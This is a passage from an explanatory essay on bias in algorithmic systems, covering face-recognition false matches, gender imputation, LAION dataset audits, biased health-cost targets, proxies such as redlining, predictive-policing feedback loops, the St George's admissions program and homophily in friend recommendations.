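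Small false match rates add up when a program compares each face with a long list. Suppose a shop checks every customer against 1,000 suspected thieves. If 3 in 100,000 comparisons give a false match and the comparisons are independent, an innocent customer has about a 3% chance of matching someone on the list. If the rate for that customer's group is ten times higher, the chance is about 26%. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in this way and wrongly confronted customers, including an 11-year-old girl. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years and noted higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. By March 2026, there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in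 the United States that involved a mistaken match. One of the women arrested was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not.

### The case against predicting gender

More and better pictures can reduce errors like these, but not when the correct label is missing from the program's options. In 2019, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker tested commercial face analysis services on 2,450 Instagram photographs that people had tagged with their own gender. The services were right about 98% of the time for women who were not transgender and about 70% of the time for transgender men. The services were always wrong for people who identified as neither men nor women, because the only options were "male" and "female".

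A third answer would not satisfy every critic. Os Keyes argued in 2018 that gender is for each person to say, so a program cannot assign it without consent and still respect transgender people. Keyes called the idea of such a program "a contradiction in terms". On this view, even a correct guess is objectionable, because it treats gender as something a stranger or a machine can settle by looking. Keyes also warned of practical dangers, such as automatic gender checks at public toilets.

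An acquaintance who guesses someone's gender wrong is much easier to correct than a camera at a door, which weakens the objection that people make such guesses all the time, usually correctly and without harm. Critics also point out that social expectations about how men and women look can change as people meet and argue, whereas a program keeps the same boundary until its developer moves it.

The objection is awkward for researchers who study sexism, because they often need to know people's gender and have only names or pictures. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, try to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing legitimacy from validity. A prediction is legitimate if it deserves authority over the person it describes, and a measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed to measure. If an oppressive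 state identified the members of a minority with perfect accuracy, its classification would be valid but illegitimate.

They hold that all gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They use "imputation" to mean prediction that serves only to audit or describe something in the aggregate, which can still give valid results. They rely on the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms. A recruiter who throws away applications from women is reacting to the names on them, so an auditor measuring this needs to know how recruiters read the names more than how the applicants would describe themselves. Hanna and colleagues made the same argument about observed race. However, imputation is of little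 use for measuring discrimination against nonbinary people, because it usually sorts them into the categories they reject.

Dong and Wang advise researchers to impute gender only if doing so brings a benefit they could not reasonably get otherwise. They also recommend defining what is imputed narrowly, for instance as "perceived gender based on a resume", and reporting only aggregate results, using the program's probabilities without rounding them. Suppose recruiters would perceive 60 of 100 applicants named Alex as women. A program that assigns each Alex to the more likely gender counts 100 women, whereas one that adds up the probabilities counts 60. Adding up the probabilities works only if they are accurate for the applicants in question.

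Dong and Wang apply this to three kinds of research. Pictures made by an image generator show no real people, so labeling their gender cannot insult the person shown, and perceived gender is the only gender to measure. Studies of women's screen time in films involve real people. These studies often rely on faces alone, though audiences also use voices, clothes and dialogue. Dong and Wang think identifying the actors and looking them up would probably be more valid. Guessing real people's gender from their names is no more legitimate, but it can validly measure how readers perceive a written name.

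The distinction is useful, and it explains how a researcher can object to a gender classifier at an airport and still rely on one in a study of hiring. But the word "illegitimate" is less informative than the title suggests. If every gender prediction is illegitimate and some are still permissible, calling a prediction illegitimate doesn't help anyone decide whether to permit it. That decision depends on weighing benefits against harms, which Dong and Wang leave to judgement in each case.

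### What the LAION audits found

Recent audits of training data are a good example of imputation. LAION, a German non-profit, published enormous lists of links to web pictures and their accompanying text, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The labels are whatever people wrote next to their pictures, rather than categories drawn up in advance like ImageNet's, so an auditor who wants to count men and women has to add those categories afterwards.

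*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels people by perceived gender across nearly all of a collection of about 400 million pictures. The researchers used a detection program to find the people and kept about 200 million who appeared large enough in the pictures to judge. Three AI models labelled a sample. The researchers then trained a smaller classifier on the pictures that all three models labelled the same way, and used it to label everyone they had kept. They used the same method to sort people into seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity.

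Two people checked 648 of the pictures. On race, the classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.64 and 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the two people often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

About 42% of the people in the collection appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. The researchers also searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict, people who looked Black 51% more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern about three times as often. White and East Asian people appeared with them 22% less often. The person pictured may be a victim, a police officer or a lawyer rather than a criminal, but a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions learns the association either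 way.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, audited a later and larger collection by sampling about a million links. More than half no longer worked, and the rest yielded 79,902 usable faces. The researchers labelled these with two existing programs, one of them trained on FairFace. Both programs classified most of the faces as men and 50 to 60% as White, with ages concentrated between 20 and 39. But one put the share of men at 57 to 61% and the other at over 70%. They also gave conflicting results on whether Black women were over- or underrepresented, so the finer results depend on the tool.

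A third program labelled facial expressions, and it found anger more often in men and happiness more often in women. The pictures may actually differ in this way, but the result may also come partly from bias in the program, which chose the right expression in only 66% of cases on its own test. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these two explanations without people's descriptions of themselves or labels from human observers.

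They did not test any models trained on the collection, but Girrbach and colleagues did. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated how often the accompanying pictures showed women instead of men. They compared this with the behaviour of CLIP, a type of model that represents pictures and words as lists of numbers and gives matching ones similar lists. Its lean towards women for a word *c* is

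*d*(*c*) = (*F* − *M*) / *s*,

where *F* is the average similarity between the word and a set of pictures of women, *M* is the same for men, and *s* is the standard deviation of the similarities over all the pictures. The imbalance in the data accounted for 57 to 71% of the variation in *d* between words, depending on which test pictures the researchers used. For Stable Diffusion, they generated up to 100 pictures per word and counted the women. The figure was about 64%.

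This is strong evidence that models pick up gender associations from their training pictures. The 64% figure measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, not how much of the bias the data cause. It would be 100% even if the model exaggerated every imbalance by half, turning 60% women in the data into 65% in its output, so it doesn't show whether models amplify what they learn. Girrbach and colleagues couldn't draw a conclusion about race because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not white.

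## Target variables, proxies and feedback

The image models in the LAION audits learned from pictures in which people's gender was usually visible. A model can also reproduce past treatment when its data have no column for race or sex. This can happen because the recorded outcomes are skewed, because other features indicate race or sex, or because earlier decisions determined which outcomes the data include.

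### Arrests and offences

Suppose two districts, East and West, each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom are offenders. Police arrest 60% of the offenders in East and 30% of those in West. The records show 120 offenders in East and 60 in West, or 12% and 6% of residents. A model that predicts arrests from the district matches these rates exactly, and it scores everyone in East twice as high as everyone in West, although the two groups offend equally often.

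Label bias is error in recorded outcomes that differs between groups. In this example, the difference causes the harm. If the police arrested 45% of offenders everywhere, both districts would score 9%, which is much too low but favors neither group. As with the North and South graduates, testing the model against more of the same records would not reveal the bias.

More information can make matters worse. Engineers often assume that an extra feature does no harm, since the algorithm can ignore it if it is useless. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this fails when the label is biased. To see why, suppose the same people offend again the next year, the police arrest the same shares of them, and the model also knows who was arrested the year before. Among people with no earlier arrest, the figures are:

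| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| People with no arrest last year | 880 | 940 |
| Offenders among them | 80 (9.1%) | 140 (14.9%) |
| Arrested this year | 48 (5.5%) | 42 (4.5%) |

Because the police catch a larger share of offenders in East than in West, someone with a clean record is less likely to be an offender in East, but more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrest using the district therefore wrongly ranks people with clean records in East as higher risk than those in West. A model that ignores the district at least treats them alike.

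Zanger-Tishler and colleagues propose dropping a feature if, among people who are alike in their other features, it is correlated in opposite directions with the recorded outcome and the true outcome. They prove that dropping it improves predictions of the true outcome when the model is linear in that feature.

The criterion is hard to apply because nobody has a list of true offences. Researchers using records of 25,918 felony arrests in one US county had to simulate who went on to offend. A model that included heavy policing of the area did worse when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, and better when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest records alone can't show which assumption is right.

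### Health costs in place of health needs

Medicine provides a better test, because researchers can compare the recorded target with direct evidence of illness. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one widely used product gave to 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

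At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone comparing its predictions with the target would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

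The two results are consistent because Black patients received care worth about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Lack of insurance can't explain this, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

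They then trained three new models in the same way on different targets, again without race. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

| Model trained to predict | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
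| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model trained to predict illness was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones.

The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This exercise used illnesses recorded in the year the software was meant to predict. No program has that information in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve. The new target is also imperfect, because it counts only conditions a doctor has diagnosed, and patients who get less care may have more undiagnosed illness.

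Dropping features can help when a developer must predict costs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used an artificial version of the same data, which the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model on all the available features and another without past costs and demographic details. The smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

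### What changed afterwards

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same features and training procedure. The reduction comes from a test on existing records, so it does not measure how many patients received more care. Obermeyer and colleagues began working with the company, unpaid, to put an improved version into use.

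The day after the study appeared, two New York departments wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth and told it to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies the product as Impact Pro and quotes the officials calling the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that UnitedHealth defended its product. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms that use race or ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. A review limited to such algorithms would have missed UnitedHealth's software, which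 did not use race.

Such a problem can be found with a small sample of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method that compares possible targets, and reports that it identified the least biased one in the health-cost data using 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. The comparison requires data on the alternative targets and each patient's race.

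### How data scientists choose a target

Predicting costs was a conventional choice. An industry review of the ten most widely used programs of this kind judged them by how well they predicted costs. Insurance claims contain a dollar figure for every patient, whereas no one has a direct record of each patient's need.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, asked 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, how they had chosen targets in past projects. The textbook procedure is to define a concept, design a way to measure it, and then collect data. The people they interviewed mostly started from data that somebody had collected for another purpose, and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. ("Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand.)

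Five considerations guided these choices: whether the target captured the concept, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it cost to obtain, and whether other schools or hospitals would have the same data. Fairness between groups was not one of them. The data scientists were also stricter about a model's accuracy than about whether its target captured the concept. One would not continue with a project unless the model reached a fixed accuracy score, while several accepted a less fitting target because it was simpler or cheaper.

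One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes. They began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. The features included blood measurements closely related to the new target, which made the task easier but left it unclear whether the model had found anything. The participant accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method. Another participant measured students' "academic work ethic" by how far their school grades fell short of what their test scores predicted. This measure matched later behaviour, including dropping out, but a student who had a job or cared for a sick parent could show the same shortfall.

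One team had an accurate model for flagging patients at risk of coeliac disease. A member then noticed that doctors had tested only people who already looked ill, but the clinic planned to use the model on everybody. The team found no way to fix this and abandoned the project.

The answers of fifteen people recruited through the researchers' own contacts can't show how common any of this is, but they do make the choice of cost easier to understand, since cost does well on every consideration except the first. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check. That seems right for a check on all patients together, because sicker people do cost more on average. But comparing illness with scores separately for Black and white patients is also an ordinary validity check, and it exposed the problem.

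### Deleting race and keeping the district

The health software went wrong because of its target. Deleting a protected attribute can also fail because of proxies among the remaining features.

Take two equally large groups of loan applicants, A and B. In the past a bank approved 70% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 30 points. Four-fifths of A and one-fifth of B live in district 1, and everyone else lives in district 2. If the bank treated each group the same way in both districts, its past approval rates were

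district 1: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

district 2: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%.

The bank now deletes the group column and adopts a rule that approves everyone from a district with a past approval rate above 50%. Only district 1 qualifies, so the rule approves 80% of A and 20% of B, which doubles the gap to 60 points.

The cut-off causes the increase. If the bank approved people at random at their district's old rate, it would approve 60.4% of A and 49.6% of B, and the gap would shrink to about 11 points. With a cut-off of 45%, both districts would pass and the gap would disappear. Deleting an attribute can therefore reduce, increase or remove a disparity, depending on how the bank turns scores into decisions.

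Better data would not fix the rule with the 50% cut-off. As more features reveal who belongs to which group, the rule comes closer to approving all of A and none of B, because staff used to approve more than half of A and less than half of B. The bank would do better to predict who repays instead of whom its staff used to approve, though it has repayment records only for people who got a loan.

DeDeo (2016), in *Wrong side of the tracks*, compares such features to euphemisms. Which side of the railway line someone lives on is an innocent fact, but people who say "the wrong side of the tracks" are talking about who lives there. Large datasets contain many facts of this kind. An algorithm that awards scholarships may find that physically fit students are more likely to graduate. Fitness might be a sign of persistence or of having grown up near a playground, and in the second case the rule favours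 richer families.

One could treat every feature as suspect until someone gives an acceptable explanation of why it predicts the outcome. This is demanding, and the most accurate algorithms don't come with such explanations. DeDeo also describes a mathematical way to make predictions unrelated to a protected attribute while losing as little accuracy as possible. He considers this a short-term measure at best, because it removes acceptable reasons for a correlation along with unacceptable ones. The method also requires the data to include the attribute.

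### The redlining maps

The classic example of a district standing in for race is redlining, the refusal of mortgages in whole neighbourhoods. The name refers to maps of more than 200 American cities drawn later in the 1930s by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency set up in 1933 to refinance mortgages. HOLC graded neighbourhoods from A to D and coloured the D areas red. The mapmakers openly recorded residents' race and national origin, so the grades were not neutral. A lender who later looked only at the colour of an applicant's street could have discriminated by race without asking about it.

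Economists disagree about how much harm the maps themselves did. Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder compared neighbours on either side of the lines between grades. Because HOLC often drew its lines where neighbourhoods already differed, they also looked at places with similar differences where it had drawn no line. In the following decades, home ownership and house values fell behind on the lower-graded side, and segregation increased. They concluded that the maps had caused part of these changes.

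Price Fishback and several colleagues think the maps had little effect on federal lending. HOLC had made most of its loans before it drew the maps, including many to Black homeowners and in areas it later coloured red. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which began insuring private mortgages in 1934, used its own methods and from the start avoided the neighbourhoods where most Black city-dwellers lived. The pattern of its insurance changed little after the maps were drawn. In related work, Fishback and other colleagues estimated that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas. Most already lived in poor neighbourhoods because of earlier discrimination.

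These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fishback's evidence about lending concerns two federal programmes in the 1930s. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder followed neighbourhoods for decades, during which private lenders could have acted on the maps or on similar judgements. The evidence that the FHA excluded Black neighbourhoods is stronger than the evidence that it used HOLC's maps to find them. Whether it used the maps hardly matters for a model trained on old loan records, because addresses would predict approval either way.

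### When decisions produce the next data

After the bank adopts its 50% rule, nobody in district 2 gets a loan. The next records will show approval rates of 100% and 0%, and no one in district 2 can prove the bank wrong by repaying a loan. Police forces have the same problem, because officers discover crimes only in the places they go.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this process with a simple model. A police force has one officer and two districts. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each district. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, a new ball of that colour goes into the urn.

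Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 balls for one and 40 for the other. The officer goes to the first district 60% of the time, so on average 60% of the crimes the officer finds are there. The expected share stays at 60% forever, so adding records does not correct the original imbalance. The actual long-run share varies by chance and follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely.

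If the crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose district A has a rate of 10% and B a rate of 11%, with *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ balls in the urn. New balls arrive in the proportion 10*n*ₐ to 11*n*ᵦ, so B's advantage compounds and its share tends to 100% with certainty, whereas a fair allocation would give it 52%.

This result is correct, but it describes a very distant limit. Apart from chance fluctuations, *n*ₐ grows like *n*ᵦ to the power 10/11. Starting from one ball each, B would reach 90% of the total only after about 9¹¹, or 31 billion, recorded crimes. With rates this close, a police force's initial records matter much more than the feedback's tendency to run away.

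The process speeds up if the rates differ more or if the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, 56.7% would go to the area with more crime. Over 1,000 simulated days, that area's share converged to 100%. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had earlier found a similar effect when they simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial policing program, in the same city.

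Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because residents report them whether or not an officer is there. If one district has twice as much crime as the other, and reports count as much as discoveries, the model gives it 73% of patrols in the long run, rather than the 67% that would match its share of crime. Without reports, it would get all the patrols. If the districts have equal crime rates, even a small, steady flow of reports leads to an equal division of patrols.

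Discarding some of the data can also break the loop. If the officer spends 90% of the time in one district, the police should discard 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other district. The remaining crimes are in proportion to the true rates. In simulations covering a year, PredPol's predictions with this correction fluctuated around the correct values.

The correction works only if officers find crime at its true rate in each district they visit. If they stop and search more people per visit in one district than in another, the corrected records will converge on the wrong answer, as they would for East and West. These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show how a feedback loop could develop, but not that one has developed in any city's program. A program based mainly on residents' reports of burglary should be much less prone to such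 a loop than one based on drug arrests.

### St George's, where a program copied the staff

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used one of the first computer programs found to discriminate. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it to save work in choosing applicants for interview, and hoped it would also make the choices more consistent. He studied how the selectors decided and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95% with theirs. From 1982 the school used it for all initial selection.

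*A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes the Commission for Racial Equality's finding that women and people from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The program used race and sex because the selectors' decisions had depended on them. According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias.

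St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had names that did not sound European, compared with 5% at Westminster, where no such program had come to light. The editorial called this "more worrying than reassuring".

### Whether people do any better

Defenders of algorithms can cite St George's in their defence. The selectors had discriminated before the program existed, and the program put their habits in a form that others could examine. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) develops this into a general argument. People accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know their own reasons. With a program, an investigator can ask which data it learned from and what it was built to predict. The investigator can also change one fact about an applicant and rerun the program to see whether the score changes,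 which is impossible with a manager's decision.

The last of these tests is less useful for a rule that leaves out race. Changing a patient's race in the health software, for example, would not have changed its output, so the question about the target was the important one there. Kleinberg and colleagues emphasize that question, and they distinguish the program that scores applicants from the procedure that produced it because human choices enter through the procedure.

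The health case also supports the claim that computer programs are easier to repair than human judgement. Doctors made the final decision about most patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the care programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the target to health, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, would have raised the share to 26.9%.

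People also use proxies. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) examines 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked, or patted down, 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. When the researchers compared people with equal chances of carrying a weapon, estimated from what the officers had written down, officers were still about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic people than white people.

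A standard analysis that adjusts for everything on the officers' forms puts the gap at 3 to 4 points. But the forms include "furtive movements", a reason that officers recorded more often for some racial groups than for others and that poorly predicted who had a weapon. Adjusting for it treats it as a valid reason. The 15-point estimate is also uncertain because nobody knows whether the people officers did not frisk were armed. Jung and colleagues calculate that a large gap would remain even if their estimates of risk were off by half the average rate of finding weapons.

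Other tests of human decisions can be harder to interpret. A common one compares how often searches of different groups succeed. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) report that this test suggests discrimination against white people in a third of California's large police agencies. Their own version, which also accounts for how often officers search each group, finds consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities across the state. Such different results from two reasonable tests support the view that human discrimination is difficult to prove.

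The argument is weaker in practice. At St George's, many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. The program had done all the initial selection for about four years when two lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, went to the commission in December 1986. Companies usually keep their programs secret, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access to the health software's inputs, outputs and target as a rare opportunity. By industry estimates, programs of that type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

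Kleinberg and colleagues accept much of this. They want the law to require firms to store their training data and make them available for examination, and warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect. They also report an estimate that New York could, in principle, jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime if it used an algorithm to choose whom to detain, and that Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most. This estimate is a projection from past cases, and its accuracy depends on how well the courts recorded what released defendants went on to do.

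Human decisions can also be examined when there are records of them. Jung and colleagues could study the New York stops because officers had to fill in a standard form after each one. Medical schools in the 1980s had no comparable record of their applicants' race, so the commission recommended adding a question about it to the national application form.

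## Homophily, or sorting people by similarity

A bank that scores applicants by district judges them partly by their neighbours. Social networks and online shops similarly use what a person's contacts have done and liked to decide whom or what to show that person next. This works because connected people tend to resemble each other, which sociologists call homophily.

Homophily can refer to an observation about social ties or to an assumption that people build into models, and the two uses are easy to confuse. As an observation, it means that links between similar people are more common than links between dissimilar ones. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2021), in *Birds of a Feather*, call it a property of social systems and say that it does not mean liking people who resemble oneself. As an assumption, it is a rule in a program. In a 2007 model by Damon Centola and colleagues, for example,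 neighbours with no cultural traits in common could drop their tie and look for new contacts, and the model then produced separate cultural groups.

Wendy Chun argues in "Queerying Homophily", an essay in the book by Apprich and colleagues, that network scientists turned the observation that similar people tend to connect into an assumption, and so made segregation look natural.

Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, use a simple measure of homophily, subtracting a group's share of the population from the share of its links that stay inside the group. In a sample of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, the smaller of two age groups made up 30% of users and sent 72% of its links to its own members, which gives a score of 0.42. A score of zero means no tendency either way. A group with a negative score is heterophilic, meaning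 its members link to outsiders more than chance would predict.

### How recommenders use similarity

A nearest-neighbour recommender finds the people whose past choices are most like a user's and suggests what they chose. It assumes that people who agreed before will agree again.

Friend suggestions use link prediction, or guessing which unconnected people will connect. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) compares five methods. "Two-hops" counts how many of the accounts a user follows also follow the candidate. "Common-followed" counts the accounts that the user and the candidate both follow. Personalized PageRank simulates a random walk along the links from the user's account, often returning to the start, and suggests the account visited most. Twitter's "Who to follow" uses such a walk to find a small circle of accounts close to the user, then ranks the accounts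 that this circle follows. Node2Vec turns each account's position in the network into a list of numbers and suggests the account with the most similar list.

None of the five methods uses anyone's race or sex, but the links can still carry that information. Suppose a network has two groups of 1,000 people. Everyone has 100 friends, 70 of them in their own group, and friendships are otherwise random. If a program suggests a random friend of a friend, it can reach the user's own group through a friend in that group or through a friend in the other one:

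0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

So 58% of suggestions come from the user's own group, compared with 70% of existing friends. The same thing happens with any in-group share *p* between one half and 1, because

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² − *p* = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1),

which is negative in that range. If people kept replacing old friends with such suggestions, the groups would gradually mix.

Now suppose the program suggests whoever shares the most friends with the user. Two people in the same group share 5.8 friends on average (70 × 0.07 + 30 × 0.03), and two people in different groups share 4.2. This difference is modest, but it matters much more at the top of the list, where the program picks. In this network, the non-friend with the most shared friends belongs to the user's group about 95% of the time. This rule would separate the groups further, although it starts from the same network.

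*Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a similar point with simulated networks that grow by triadic closure, in which two people with a mutual friend become friends. Networks that readily linked people with different values stayed integrated, while networks that rarely did so became segregated even if they started out mixed.

### Simulations of minority visibility

Besides separating people, recommendations can cause harm by affecting who gets attention. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis that includes the comparison of the five methods, Ferrara (2026) argues that networks are not neutral and that algorithms can use them in ways that further marginalize groups already on the margins.

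For the comparison, Ferrara and colleagues generated networks of 1,000 accounts, with 30% in a minority group. They varied each group's homophily from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and made four networks for each combination. Values below 0.5 mean that a group's members tend to link to the other group. In every round, each account followed the method's top suggestion and dropped a random existing link. After 30 rounds, the researchers measured the minority's share of the top 10% of accounts by PageRank, a score that is higher for accounts followed by other important accounts.

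The results depended on the method and on how homophilic each group was at the start. Personalized PageRank, Who to follow and two-hops usually left the minority's visibility about the same, but they lowered it when both groups were heterophilic or both had a homophily of 0.8. If the minority started at 0.9 and the majority at 0.7, however, they could increase it. Common-followed caused the largest changes, in both directions, and Node2Vec caused smaller and more balanced ones. But when both groups were homophilic, these two methods increased the share of links inside the minority, so a method can do fairly well on visibility and still increase segregation.

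The calculation above also helps explain the losses among heterophilic groups. If 30% of a person's friends are in their own group, a friend of a friend is still from that group 58% of the time. Minority accounts in such a network owe much of their prominence to majority followers, so they lose some of it when suggestions direct those followers to other majority accounts. This fits common-followed and Node2Vec, which greatly increased links within the majority. It does not fully explain the other three methods, under which links within the minority grew while its visibility fell. When the majority was heterophilic, the minority also tended to start with more than its 30% share of top places, so losing visibility did not necessarily leave it underrepresented.

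Fabbri and colleagues used a more realistic network, the Tuenti sample of 2.8 million links. They changed some users' group labels and redirected some links to create minorities of different sizes and degrees of homophily. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three suggestions, which they could accept or refuse. A sufficiently homophilic minority gained a disproportionate share of exposure under every recommendation method tested. A heterophilic minority, which sent only 5% of its links to its own members, lost exposure. In both groups, suggestions came to concentrate on a few users, so a group could gain on average while most of its members gained little. The network and the recommendation method affected the results more than how users decided whether to accept suggestions.

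In both studies, a minority whose members mostly follow outsiders is at risk, which suggests that homophily does not always hurt minorities. But both are simulations, and Ferrara and colleagues had every account accept every suggestion. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026), another simulation, leaves out other ways people find accounts, including shares and likes from accounts they follow. The tendency to favour popular accounts has better support, since Ferrara and colleagues cite earlier research that found it on Twitter, Tumblr and Flickr.

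### The housing study behind the word

Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced "homophily" in a 1954 essay on friendship in two American housing projects. "Craftown", in New Jersey, had about 700 families, all white. "Hilltown", in Pittsburgh, had about 800, roughly half of them Black and half white. According to *Modeling Homophily* (Lombardo, Nerli Ballati and Di Padova, 2016), the essay defined the term as a tendency for friendship to form between people "alike in some designated respects". They could be alike in status, such as race or education, or in values.

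*Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021) draws on the essay and Merton's papers to report that close friends in both projects were almost always of the same race and sex. The finding about sex arose partly because the survey did not count spouses as friends, and 75% of the Hilltown respondents were married.

To study values, interviewers asked Hilltown's residents to name their three closest friends. They also asked whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether the two groups got along in Hilltown. Lazarsfeld and Merton called residents "liberal" if they said yes to both questions, "illiberal" if they said no to both, and "ambivalent" if they opposed living together but said the two groups got along. Among white residents, 34% were liberal, 45% ambivalent and 21% illiberal.

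White liberals named other liberals as friends 43% more often than chance would predict, and illiberals 53% less often. Illiberals named one another 30% more often, but this figure is based on only 12 friendships, where chance predicted nine. A count of 12 or more would occur by luck about one time in five. Merton, Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda, who had studied the projects together, warned in an unpublished report that such numbers were too small for reliable estimates.

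In the second half of the essay, Lazarsfeld proposed as a general explanation that people who agree about race stay friends because they enjoy having their opinions confirmed, whereas disagreement strains a friendship. His model treated ambivalence as a temporary state that people would leave by becoming liberal or illiberal. But the interviewers had questioned each household only once, so they had not seen any friendships form or end, or anyone's views change.

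### What later users left out

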